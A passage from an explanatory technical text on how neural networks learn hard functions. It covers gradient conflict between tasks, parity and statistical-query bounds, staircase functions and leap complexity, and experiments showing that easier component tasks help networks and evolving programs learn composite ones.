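Conflicting gradients are one explanation of how tasks can harm each other. Baxter shows that when a network is trained on several tasks, the gradient for a shared parameter is the average of the gradients for the separate tasks. If raising the parameter would reduce the error on one task but increase it on another, their gradients partly or wholly cancel.

Suppose two tasks share a single parameter w. The loss on task A is (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1, and the loss on task B is (w + 1)², which is lowest at w = −1. At w = 0 the gradients are −2 and +2. Their average is zero, so training on both stops there with a loss of 1 on each task, although training on either task alone would bring its loss to zero. This is the same kind of compromise as the answer of 7 from the network without a context cue.

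The compromise need not be even. If the loss on task B is nine times as large, 9(w + 1)², training moves w away from task A's optimum and settles at w = −0.8. The loss on task A is then 3.24, which is worse than the 1 it had at w = 0, before any training.

Two tasks conflict when a small step that lowers one task's loss raises the other's. We can check for this by multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding up the products. A negative sum means the tasks conflict. In the five-node graph, breadth-first and depth-first search take the same first step but then need different outputs from the same state, so their gradients are likely to conflict from the second step on.

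A network with enough spare parameters could use different ones for different tasks, so conflict during training doesn't prove that no good joint solution exists. But gradient descent has to find such a solution while the tasks' gradients push the shared parameters in different directions, and Baxter's bound doesn't cover whether it will succeed.

### Sharing some layers and not others

The simplest way to avoid conflict is to train a separate network for each task, but this gives up any benefit from sharing. Li and colleagues propose a compromise, a branching network called AutoBRANE. All the tasks start in a common trunk, and at each layer the method can divide them into smaller groups with their own parameters, keeping similar tasks together for more layers.

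The method groups tasks by how well each one does when trained alongside each of the others. Training a network on every combination would take too long, so the method trains one network on all the tasks in a group and uses its gradients to estimate how the loss would change with further training on various random subsets of those tasks. It then groups the tasks that appear to do well together and repeats the process at the next layer. In tests on eight kinds of model, the estimates were within 5% of the true values.

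The resulting tree put breadth-first search next to Bellman-Ford, and Prim's algorithm next to Dijkstra's. It groups algorithms by similarity, and the method doesn't assume that any algorithm is a component of another.

Li and colleagues trained networks on graphs of 16 nodes and tested them on graphs of 64. These are some of the scores, out of 100, for a recent type of network called an edge transformer:

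| Algorithm | Separate networks | One shared network | Branching network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman-Ford | 89.9 | 90.3 | 96.7 |
| Dijkstra | 91.9 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| Prim | 93.0 | 71.9 | 92.8 |
| Floyd-Warshall (shortest routes between all pairs) | 61.5 | 76.9 | 82.8 |
| Depth-first search | 65.6 | 51.4 | 42.6 |
| Average of all twelve | 86.0 | 83.6 | 87.3 |

Sharing the entire network lowered the score on Prim's algorithm by 21 points, and branching recovered nearly all of that loss. The score on Floyd-Warshall improved with sharing and improved further with branching. Averaging the shared network's scores across algorithms would have hidden both effects.

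The paper's headline gain of 3.7% is the branching network's improvement over the fully shared one. Its gain over separate networks is only 1.3 points. With an older type of network, separate training did slightly better, scoring 75.2 against 74.6 for branching and 71.6 for full sharing. Branching also took more computing time there, 10.8 hours against 3.2 for the separate networks, but it used less memory because it stores fewer parameters than twelve networks do.

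Branching lowered the depth-first search score further, from 51.4 to 42.6. Interference may not fully explain the low scores, because depth-first search is hard for networks even on its own. In *Mind The Gap* (2025), networks trained only on depth-first search reached about 99% on graphs of the sizes they had trained on, but did much worse on larger ones.

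## What gradient descent can see of a hard function

A network can fail on a function even when no other task interferes. The standard example is parity, the rule that connects the light bulb to its ten switches. Sixty good records of the bulb are enough to determine which switches matter, but gradient descent can hardly use them, because the gradient contains almost no information about which switches those are.

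### Parity on three bits

If we write a one as −1 and a zero as +1, a *parity* on k of n bits is the product of those k bits. It is +1 if an even number of them are ones and −1 if an odd number are. The other n − k bits have no effect, and the learner doesn't know which k bits matter.

With three bits there are eight possible inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁x₂x₃ | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
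| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose the label is x₁x₂x₃ and we know that x₁ and x₂ are both +1. Two rows fit, one with the label +1 and one with −1. The same happens for every other setting of x₁ and x₂, so knowing two of the three relevant bits doesn't help us predict the label. Likewise, someone who knew the positions of nine of the light bulb's ten switches could still only guess whether it was on.

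The last two columns agree in four of the eight rows. So if the true rule is x₁x₂x₃, a learner that guesses x₁x₂ is right half the time, which is no better than chance, even though it has found two of the three bits.

Any two different parities are *uncorrelated* when the inputs are uniformly random. If we multiply them, the bits they share cancel (since each bit times itself is 1), leaving the parity of the bits that appear in only one of them. That product is +1 and −1 equally often, so its average is zero. A guess with almost all the right bits therefore scores no better than a guess with none of them.

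### Why the gradient carries so little information

Let p(x) be the network's output, h(x) the correct label and w one of the parameters. Let g(x) be the rate at which the output for x changes as w changes. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for w is

average of p(x)g(x) − average of h(x)g(x)

Only the second average depends on the target function h, so all the information the gradient contains about the relevant bits is in the correlation between the label and g.

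The function g can't correlate well with many parities at once. Parities are uncorrelated with each other, so they behave like perpendicular directions, and the squares of g's correlations with all of them add up to at most the average of g², which we can take to be 1. If there are N parities, the average squared correlation is therefore at most 1/N. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves the corresponding result for whole networks, where the variance of the gradient across N uncorrelated target functions is at most G²/N, and G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters.

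For the light bulb, N is about 17 trillion, so a typical correlation is at most about one part in four million. An average over P random examples has a sampling error of roughly 1/√P, so detecting a correlation that small would take about 17 trillion examples, as many as there are sets of switches to try. The gradient could line up with one parity, but then it would have no correlation with the others, so computing it would amount to testing a single guess.

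Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tested this experimentally. They chose a random subset of d bits and trained a network with a hidden layer of 10d units, which is large enough to represent every parity on those bits. Accuracy fell as d increased, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training. A deeper or wider network would not avoid the problem, since the theorem holds for any architecture. But the theorem applies only when the relevant bits are unknown, and a suitably designed network can learn the parity of *all* the bits.

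Gradient descent can also learn parities on a few bits. There are only 4,060 ways to choose three bits from 30. Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that various networks learn a parity on k of n bits in about n^O(k) steps, meaning n raised to a power proportional to k. This is close to the best possible for methods that use approximate averages. The loss barely falls for a long stretch, called a *plateau*, and then drops suddenly. They show that during the plateau the network's weights move steadily towards the solution rather than searching at random, but neither the loss nor the accuracy reflects this until near the end.

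### Statistical queries

The statistical-query model turns this argument into a limit on a whole class of learners. Michael Kearns introduced the model in the 1990s to design learners that tolerate wrong labels (Reyzin, 2020, *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*). A statistical-query learner chooses a function q of an input and its label, and a tolerance τ, and receives some number within τ of the true average of q, but never an individual example. A gradient computed over a large batch is this kind of average.

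If the possible targets include N uncorrelated functions, a learner with tolerance τ needs at least

(Nτ² − 1) / 2

queries to find a function whose correlation with the target is at least τ. The reason is that the learner may keep receiving the answer zero. Such an answer rules out only the targets that have a correlation of more than τ with the query, and there can be at most 1/τ² of those, because the squared correlations add up to at most 1. With a tolerance of 0.01, each query rules out at most 10,000 of the 17 trillion sets of switches. The formula gives a minimum of about 865 million queries (it is half what the simple argument gives, because it also covers functions that are slightly correlated).

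If the parity can involve any subset of n bits, N is 2ⁿ. For a hundred bits and the same tolerance, the minimum is about 6 × 10²⁵ queries.

None of this makes parity hard in itself. If the labels are correct, the shortcut of eliminating unknowns from equations (Gaussian elimination) learns it easily. Go back to writing bits as 0 and 1, and let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be 1 for the relevant bits and 0 for the others. Each record gives an equation in which only odd or even counts:

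| Record | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | c₁ + c₃ = 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | c₂ + c₃ = 1 |

Subtracting the top equation from the middle one leaves c₂ = 1, since −1 is odd. The bottom equation then gives c₃ = 0, and the top one gives c₁ = 1. So the label is the parity of bits 1 and 2. Solving for a hundred switches takes about a million steps of this kind, which a computer does in a fraction of a second.

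Elimination works because it combines individual records exactly, whereas averaging mixes them. Noiseless parity is therefore hard for learners that resemble gradient descent, but it is not inherently hard. When some labels are wrong, Reyzin reports that the best general method known takes time 2^O(n/log n), only slightly better than exponential.

Real training isn't quite a statistical-query method either. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that weak gradients don't prove that stochastic gradient descent can't learn parity. The gradient on a single example depends on that example's label, and the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from a list of such gradients. The known networks that exploit this are artificial, with parts built to carry out the steps of another algorithm. For ordinary networks, the bound is a good guide and experiments support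 it, but it hasn't been proved for every way of training them.

The bound is unconditional. It comes only from counting how many candidates an approximate average can rule out, so it doesn't depend on the exponential-time hypothesis, which OpenAI and, separately, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted in October 2026. According to Computational Complexity, one result that did depend on the hypothesis was that no method for finding k mutually linked points in a large network is much faster than brute force.

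### Climbing a staircase

Now change the target from x₁x₂x₃ to

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

This function depends on the same three bits and still includes the parity, but gradient descent learns it far more easily. *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) calls it a *staircase function* because each term uses the bits from the previous term plus one new bit.

A unit in a network multiplies each input bit by a weight, adds the results, and passes the total through a curve. The gradient for the weight on bit j depends on how strongly the label correlates with (slope of the curve at that total) × xⱼ.

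At first all the weights are small, so the slope is nearly the same for every input. The gradient for each weight then depends on the correlation between y and the bit that weight multiplies. For bit 1, y × x₁ = 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, which averages 1. For bit 2, y × x₂ = x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₁x₃, which averages zero, as does the product for every remaining bit. So the gradient gives a clear direction only for the weight on bit 1.

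Once that weight has grown, the slope depends on x₁. The gradient for bit 2 now includes the correlation between y and x₁x₂, which is 1. When both weights have grown, the slope also contains the product x₁x₂, and multiplying this by x₃ gives the last term of the staircase:

| Weights that have grown | The slope now includes | New match with the label | Next weight to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A constant | x₁ | Bit 1 |
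| Bit 1 | x₁ | x₁x₂ | Bit 2 |
| Bits 1 and 2 | x₁x₂ | x₁x₂x₃ | Bit 3 |

If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, the first two matches are missing. The weight on bit 1 gets a signal only through the x₂x₃ term in the slope, and the size of that term is proportional to the product of two small starting weights. With 100 input bits and typical starting weights of 0.1, that product is about 0.01. For a parity on ten bits, the corresponding product of nine weights is about a billionth.

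Abbe and colleagues trained the same five-layer network on a staircase function and on a lone parity, with ten relevant bits out of 30 and the same training settings. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly but made no progress on the parity. Measurements during training showed that it learned the staircase's terms in order, from short to long, although nobody had arranged the examples that way.

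They also proved that a network can learn, in polynomial time, any staircase function with a moderate number of terms. The proof is for a network with sparse random connections, trained one unit at a time by an unusual method, so it doesn't cover the network in their experiment.

### Leap complexity

Some staircase functions add more than one new bit in a single step. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ starts with one bit and then adds two at once. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this with the *leap*. When a function is written as a sum of products of bits, each ordering of the products has a largest number of new bits that any product adds to those already seen. The leap is the smallest value of this number over all orderings.

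A full staircase has leap 1, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 2, and a lone parity on k bits has leap k. The new bits don't have to extend the previous product. For instance, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has leap 1, because the single-bit terms introduce all four bits and the long product adds no new ones.

The paper's main conjecture is that the time needed to learn a function f with d inputs, of which a fixed number matter, is

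Θ̃(d^max(Leap(f), 2))

The symbol Θ̃ means that the time grows at this rate, neither faster nor slower, apart from logarithmic factors. Each training step takes time proportional to d, so the number of steps is on the order of d^max(Leap(f) − 1, 1). When every step uses a fresh example, this is also the number of examples. Here are three functions of the same six bits, with d = 100 and constants left out:

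| Target | Leap | Steps | With d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | d⁵ | 10 billion |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| Full staircase from x₁ to x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | d | 100 |

The last column is useful only for comparing the rows, since the constants can be large. A single intermediate term reduces the number by a factor of a million.

The terms help only a learner that can build on them. Abbe and colleagues proved that any kernel method, which combines a fixed set of features instead of learning new ones, needs on the order of d⁶ examples for all three functions.

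Parts of the conjecture are theorems:

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Two-layer networks can learn a function of bits from on the order of d examples only if its leap is 1, and can learn almost all functions with leap 1 | Proved in 2022, for very wide networks |
| A learner that uses only approximate correlations with the label needs at least on the order of d^Leap queries for bits, or d^(Leap/2) for Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs | Proved |
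| Two-layer networks learn certain nested sums in on the order of d^(Leap − 1) steps | Proved for Gaussian inputs and a modified training method |
| Standard training takes d^max(Leap, 2) time for general functions | Conjectured |

The 2022 result comes from *The merged-staircase property*, by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz. The word "almost" is needed because some functions with leap 1 have symmetries that prevent the network from making progress. These exceptions require exact relationships between the sizes of the terms, so a small random change to those sizes would remove them.

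The modified method in the 2023 proof trains one layer at a time and keeps the weights from becoming too large. Experiments with ordinary training agree with the conjecture. On a function of 14 bits with steps of 1, 4, 4 and 5 new bits, the loss fell in stages, with a plateau before each large step. On the three-bit staircase, hidden among 50 bits, the loss had no plateaus, and the weights settled on the right bits in under 5,000 training steps.

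A network can find the relevant bits and still have trouble learning the function. With Gaussian inputs, a two-layer network quickly found the three relevant inputs but struggled to fit the function, while a five-layer network did better. The theory also assumes that the number of relevant bits stays fixed as d grows. When there are many relevant bits, a network can identify all of them from single-bit terms but may still have to construct a long parity.

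Changing the training method can also beat the conjectured rate, which assumes squared error and a single use of each example. According to *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025), reusing batches or changing the loss function can greatly reduce the number of examples needed for some functions of Gaussian inputs. Neither change makes parity easy to learn, because the statistical-query bound covers every query about an input and its label.

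### Parts that show in the label

A staircase function has its easier parts added to the label. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) study a family of functions they call the random hierarchy model. Deep networks learn these functions even though the parts are never labelled or added to the label.

It produces each input from its label, much as a grammar produces a sentence:

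1. A rule replaces the label with a string of s high-level features. There are m possible strings for each label, and the program picks one at random.
2. Each of those features is replaced in the same way by one of its own m strings of lower-level features.
3. This continues for L levels, and the learner receives only the bottom string and the label.

Strings that can replace the same feature are *synonyms*. No string can stand for two different features, so the input always determines the label. The experimenters choose the rules at random and then keep them fixed.

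Suppose there are eight labels, eight features at each level and eight synonyms for each, with s = 2 and L = 3. An input then has 2³ = 8 symbols. Producing it takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 replacements with eight options each, so there are 8 × 8⁷, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues found that the number of examples a deep network needs is approximately

P* ≈ n_c × m^L

where n_c is the number of labels. That is 8 × 8³ = 4,096 here, or one in every 4,096 possible inputs. They count a function as learned when the error is below a tenth of what random guessing would give. The formula is most accurate when m is large. Networks with only two layers needed a number of examples proportional to the total number of inputs, which grows exponentially with the input's length.

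Deep networks can do this because the low-level features correlate with the label. At the start of the input, for example, synonymous pairs of symbols are interchangeable, so they occur equally often with any given label. Pairs that stand for different features usually have different frequencies, because random rules are uneven. A table of how often each pair occurs with each label therefore shows which pairs are synonyms. Replacing each pair with the feature it stands for shortens the input from eight symbols to four, and the same procedure works at the next level.

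The number of examples needed depends on how this unevenness compares with sampling error. For each label, m^L = 512 sequences of choices lead to the first pair. There are 64 different pairs, so each comes from about eight sequences on average. A random count that averages eight typically varies by about √8, or 35%. Detecting this variation requires enough examples to bring the sampling error down to about 35% or less. With 8 × 64 = 512 combinations of label and pair, 4,096 examples give an average of eight per combination, so the sampling error is also about 35%.

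Measurements inside the networks fit this explanation. When Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in the input, the activations in the deeper layers of a trained network hardly changed. Networks needed about as many training examples to develop this insensitivity as they did to perform well.

They then chose rules that made every feature equally common with every label. The hierarchy was as deep as before, but deep networks performed close to chance even when trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs, particularly when there were more than two features per level. With two labels, two features and two synonyms, these rules give the parity function.

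Suppose feature A is replaced by 00 or 01, and feature B by 10 or 11. The first bit alone then distinguishes A from B. If instead A is replaced by 00 or 11 and B by 01 or 10, each bit is 0 half the time for both features, so only the two bits together distinguish them.

### When other functions are needed

Whether a network needs help from other functions therefore depends on how strongly the target's label correlates with its parts, not just on how many parts there are. In Rivest and Sloan's tax example, nobody counts as a dependant unless the taxpayer provides more than half of their support, so that fact correlates with the final label even if the learner is never trained on it separately. By contrast, a parity's label doesn't correlate with any smaller set of its bits. *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo et al., 2025) states that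 every efficiently computable function, including parity, becomes learnable if there is a training set for each of the small functions in one of its decompositions.

The leap also gives a way to predict which extra functions would help. Suppose half the examples come from a hard function A and half from a helper B, and a cue bit c is +1 for A and −1 for B. The mixture is then the single function

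½(A + B + cA − cB)

This contains both A and B as terms, so an interleaved mixture has a leap of its own. Let A be the parity on six bits, with d = 100 and constants left out as before:

| Helper B | Leap of the mixture | Conjectured steps |
|---|---|---|
| None (isolated training) | 6 | 10 billion |
| x₇x₈x₉ | 6 | 10 billion |
| x₁ | 5 | 100 million |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10,000 |

The numbers are calculated on the assumption that the mixture isn't one of the rare exceptions to the conjecture. A helper on unrelated bits doesn't reduce the largest leap, however easy the helper is to learn. The simplest component, x₁, removes only one bit from that leap, while x₁x₂x₃ cuts it in half. Although x₁x₂x₃ is harder to learn than x₁, it is a much better helper because it leaves fewer bits of the parity to find at once.

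## A hard function trained with and without its parts

The step counts in that table rest on a conjecture, but Michaud and colleagues ran an experiment of almost the same design. Their hard function is a parity on 16 bits, and its helper functions are four parities on four bits each. They wanted to know whether a network meant for one narrow task can learn it from examples of that task alone.

### Parities with control bits

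Each input consists of *task bits*, which are random, and *control bits*, which serve as the context cue. Each control bit stands for a fixed set of task bits, and the label is the parity of all the sets whose control bits are on. In this small version, the first control bit stands for task bits 1 and 4, and the second for task bits 3 and 6:

| Control bits | Task bits | Task bits that count | Label |
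|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | 1 0 1 1 0 0 | 1 and 4 | 0 |
| 0 1 | 1 0 1 1 0 0 | 3 and 6 | 1 |
| 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 0 0 | 1, 3, 4 and 6 | 1 |
| 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 1 1 | 1, 3, 4 and 6 | 0 |

The first three rows have the same task bits and differ only in their control bits. In the third row, where both control bits are on, the label is the parity of the two labels above it. This holds for any task bits because the two components use sets of bits that don't overlap. So a network that can already compute both components only has to combine two values. But it has to learn which task bits each control bit stands for.

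Michaud and colleagues call this problem *compositional multitask sparse parity*. Their main experiment has 64 task bits and four control bits, each assigned four task bits. They trained 40 networks on equal shares of five functions. Four of these were the components, each with one control bit on. The fifth was the composite, which has all four control bits on, so its label depends on 16 task bits. They trained another 40 networks on the composite alone. The networks within each group differed in their random starting points, and each network could use up to two billion examples.

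### Results with and without the components

With the components in the data, 27 of the 40 networks learned the composite. With the composite alone, none did.

The successful networks usually needed fewer than 200 million examples. The paper doesn't say explicitly whether this count covers all five functions or only the composite, but all five is the natural reading. Batches held 10,000 examples in the mixed runs and 2,000 in the isolated ones, so on that reading a typical successful network needed at most 20,000 updates and 40 million examples of the composite. Every isolated network had fifty times as many of both. If the count covers only the composite, a typical successful run took up to 100,000 updates and a billion examples in all, which is still only a tenth of the updates and half the examples that each isolated network had.

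Isolated training could still work occasionally, even though all forty runs failed. If 7% of isolated runs succeeded, all forty would still fail about one time in twenty. Longer runs might also do better. Including the components doesn't guarantee success, since 13 of the mixed runs failed. At that rate, though, three runs from different starting points would all fail only about 3% of the time.

### Why the components help

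There are 635,376 ways to choose four bits from 64, and about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 16. Finding the four small sets separately therefore involves about 2.5 million candidates, roughly 190 million times fewer than for the large set. The number of candidates limits how much a network can learn from the gradient, as it did for the light bulb, even though the network doesn't try them one by one. The mixture introduces the 16 bits four at a time, so its leap is 4 instead of 16.

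Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer computes the four small parities and the second combines them. The network would then never have to learn a parity on 16 raw bits, only one on four values that it already has. If this is right, a network with a single hidden layer should do worse on the same mixture:

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Networks that learned the composite |
|---|---|---|
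| Two, with 128 units each | 25,602 | 27 of 40 |
| One, with 128 units | 9,090 | 19 of 40 |
| One, with 361 units | 25,633 | 16 of 40 |

A gap as large as 27 against 19 would occur by chance about one time in ten. The difference in speed is clearer, as the deeper networks learned much faster than either kind of shallow one. The widest network has about as many parameters as the deep one, so the advantage probably comes from depth rather than size.

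A network with one hidden layer has no second layer in which to combine the parities, yet nearly half of the narrower shallow networks learned the composite. Michaud and colleagues point out in a footnote that mixed training must therefore have some benefit besides letting one layer build on another's results. Perhaps training on the components concentrates the network's weights on the 16 bits that matter, though they didn't test this explanation. A parity on 16 known bits is still not easy to learn, but it has only 65,536 input patterns, compared with 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for all 64 bits.

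They also didn't try mixing the composite with parities on unrelated bits, which would show whether just any easier parity helps. Indirect evidence comes from an older task with several parities but no composites. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) modelled each parity as if the network learned it separately, at a speed proportional to its share of the examples. Once fitted to a network trained on one parity, the model predicted when a network trained on five would learn each of them. This would be surprising if unrelated parities helped one another much.

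### Keeping the composite and dropping the rest

Someone who wants only the composite could try training on the mixture and then removing whatever the composite doesn't use. Michaud and colleagues tried this on networks that had learned two separate families of functions, each made up of three small parities and their composite. They removed the units that mattered least to one composite, then trained the networks briefly on that composite to repair the damage.

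The results varied between networks. In many, the two families shared units, so some ability on the other family could still be recovered even after the heaviest pruning that preserved the first composite. Training the network for another 10,000 steps on the first composite alone, with a penalty that pushed the weights of whole units towards zero, worked better. The network kept the first composite and permanently lost the second. It therefore needed examples of the components to learn the composite, but not to keep it.

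Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is in real applications. They point out that many narrow systems do learn from narrow data. A self-driving car, for instance, doesn't need to train on a large collection of text.

### Replacing parity with NAND

Parity also has a drawback as a model of hierarchy, because a parity of parities is just one longer parity, regardless of which bits came in at which level. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) therefore combines the parts with NAND, which is false only when both inputs are true.

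In the task, *hierarchical sparse parity*, the functions form trees. The root of each tree is a parity on a few bits, and every other function is the NAND of its parent's output and a small parity of its own, so the parent is the component and the child is the composite. The order of composition matters because moving one of the small parities to a different level usually changes the answer.

NAND also gives partial credit. Suppose a network knows one of the two inputs but not the other. Half the time the known input is false, so the answer must be true. The other half of the time, the answer depends on the unknown input and is a coin toss. If we measure loss in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss, the best possible values are:

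| Inputs to the NAND that the network knows | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 bits |
| One | 0.5 bits |
| Both | 0 bits |

Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 32 such functions. Each was the NAND of one bit of its own and a three-bit parity that it shared with seven other functions. On the function they examined most closely, the network had learned the function's own bit by step 750. The loss then stayed near half a bit for about 10,000 steps, until the network learned the shared parity. It first got every test input right at step 11,400.

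A parity has no such intermediate stage, so finding three of the four components of the 16-bit composite does not reduce a network's error on it. With the NAND functions, finding each part does reduce the error, which helps to explain how this network could learn both parts without separate examples of them.

The staircase comes from a single run, and Minniti and colleagues caution that it doesn't show the network computes the two parts internally. All 32 functions were exactly right at one point in the run, but by the end 28 were.

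Another of their experiments shows that having the components in the mixture doesn't ensure that the network learns them first. It used trees with only two levels and varied how often the composites appeared. Over three runs there were 96 pairs of a composite and its component:

| Examples of each composite per example of its component | Pairs in which the network learned the composite first |
|---|---|
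| 1.1 | 0 of 96 |
| 2 | 7 of 96 |
| 5 | 73 of 96 |

In their theory, the time it takes to learn a function is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network can already compute, divided by the share of examples that require it. So if a composite is three times as hard as its component but five times as common, the network learns the composite first. This was possible because these composites depend on at most four bits, few enough for a network to learn them directly. A parity on 16 of 64 bits is so much harder than its components that a fivefold difference in frequency would hardly matter.

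After adjusting for frequency, Minniti and colleagues found that each extra level in a deeper hierarchy of 60 functions added only about 14% to the learning time. They interpret this as a mild slowdown from depth, not as evidence that the network had to learn each component before its composite.

### Evolving programs

Components can also help a learner that uses no gradients. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) made much the same comparison with evolving computer programs. The experiments used Avida, a software platform in which short programs copy themselves, with occasional random errors, and compete for processing time. Each population had 3,600 programs, and every new copy replaced an existing one, so programs that copied themselves faster became more common.

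A program could earn extra processing time by reading in strings of 32 bits and outputting the result of a logic function. Only one of the 26 available instructions, nand, performs any logic, so a program has to build every function from it. The reward doubled with each extra nand operation that a function needs at minimum:

| Function | Fewest nand operations | Processing speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
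| NOT; NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND; A or not B | 2 | 4 |
| OR; A and not B | 3 | 8 |
| NOR; XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

EQU outputs a 1 at each position where two strings agree. This is the negation of two-bit parity, but the difficulty here is in assembling the program, not in finding which bits matter. The shortest program that Lenski and colleagues could write by hand had 19 instructions. The ancestor of every population had 50 instructions and could copy itself, but it couldn't perform any logic function, and no single mutation could enable it to perform one.

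| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 124 of 360 |
| EQU alone | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU had more chances to find it. Their programs were shorter and reproduced faster, so these populations tried an average of 21.5 million different genomes, compared with 12.2 million in the populations rewarded for all nine functions.

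The middle row covers 36 environments, one for each way of withdrawing the reward from one or two simpler functions, with ten populations in each. EQU evolved at least once in every environment, so it didn't depend on any particular function or pair. The overall success rate fell from 46% to 34%, which could be due to chance. The network might also learn the 16-bit parity without one of its components, though Michaud and colleagues didn't test this. If it had found 12 of the bits from the other three components, four would remain, so the leap would still be 4.

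Lenski and colleagues had a record of every mutation, so they could also check whether EQU reused the simpler functions. In the population they studied in most detail, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them stopped it from performing EQU. The program also needed 22 of those 35 for simpler functions. A single mutation had produced EQU, but almost everything it relied on was in the program before that mutation.

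Reusing simpler functions to build EQU often broke them. Of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU, 20 broke at least one simpler function that the parent program could perform. In three populations, EQU also depended on the immediately preceding mutation, which was harmful when it appeared. One of these harmful mutations disabled NAND and cut the program's fitness by more than half, yet when Lenski and colleagues reversed it in the descendant that performed EQU, that program lost EQU. Gradient descent would be unlikely to take such a step, because it makes small changes that lower the loss.

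Lenski and colleagues could be criticized for favoring success by choosing a function whose parts were also useful. They reply that evolutionary theory requires such parts, which is fair and also applies to Michaud and colleagues' experiment. Both experiments show that a learner can exploit rewarded, reusable parts when they exist, but neither shows how often hard problems have them.

### Goals that change but share their parts

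In Avida the components earned rewards of their own. Kashtan, Noor and Alon, in *Varying environments can speed up evolution* (2007), found that evolution can also benefit from a series of goals that have parts in common. A later paper from the same group, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, gives an example with circuits made of NAND gates. The goal switches every 20 generations between

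(x XOR y) AND (w XOR z)

and

(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

The population never got a reward for XOR alone. Even though its goal kept switching, it reached a perfect circuit in fewer generations than a population with a constant goal. The speedup was larger for harder goals, growing roughly as the 0.7th power of the time needed under a constant goal. So if one goal takes ten times as long as another when the goal is constant, it takes only about twice as long when the goals vary.

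Goals that changed at random, without common parts, rarely sped up evolution and usually disrupted it. The parity experiment lacks this kind of control, which suggests here that the benefit came from the shared parts and not from variety itself.

The circuits also differed in structure. The example circuit for a constant goal had ten gates with no clear division into modules. The one for alternating goals had eleven, arranged as two XOR modules and a third module that combined their outputs. When the goal changed, a few mutations rewired the connections and left the XOR modules unchanged.

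Kashtan and colleagues explain the effect with a model small enough to solve exactly. In its simplest form, evolution adjusts two numbers, a and b. The first goal requires a + b = 1, and the second requires a − b = 1. There is also a small penalty for large values, equal to ε(a² + b²).

With only the first goal, evolution soon reaches the line a + b = 1. Every point on the line meets the goal and the points differ only in cost, so evolution then moves slowly towards a = b = ½, over a time proportional to 1/ε. The second goal adds another line, which crosses the first at a = 1, b = 0. If the goals alternate quickly, together they pull strongly towards that point from every direction. With ε = 0.01, the slowest part of the process is then about a hundred times faster than with the first goal alone.

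The model explains only part of the result. In the circuit simulations, finding any perfect solution was slow, whereas in the model a single constant goal is easy to meet and only the most efficient way of meeting it takes long to find.

The second goal also supplies information that the first lacks, since one equation can't determine two unknowns. Examples of the 16-bit parity already determine which bits matter, so its components help in a different way.

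## Transformers that learn long chains from short ones

A shallow network can compute even a long parity without building it up in steps. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, study a task in which every step needs the result of the step before. They prove that learners resembling gradient descent can't efficiently learn long chains of steps from long chains alone. They also prove that gradient descent can train a transformer to do so if the data include shorter chains. (A *transformer* is the kind of neural network behind current language models.)

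### The k-fold composition task

A permutation of N items is a table that sends each item to one of the N items, with no two going to the same place. The task has k hidden permutations, π₁ to π_k, which stay the same in every example and which the learner never sees. Each example also has k input permutations, σ₁ to σ_k, drawn at random and shown to the learner, and a starting item x. The label is the item reached by applying them in turn:

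f(σ, x) = σ_k(π_k( … σ₁(π₁(x)) … ))

One hidden permutation followed by one input permutation makes a *hop*, so the label is k hops away from x.

Wang and colleagues compare this to reading a text that needs outside knowledge. If a text says that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, the reader must already know that quarterbacks play football to work out when John plays. The text corresponds to the input permutations, and the missing fact corresponds to an entry in a hidden permutation.

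Here is an example with k = 2 and N = 3:

| Permutation | Sends 1 to | Sends 2 to | Sends 3 to |
|---|---|---|---|
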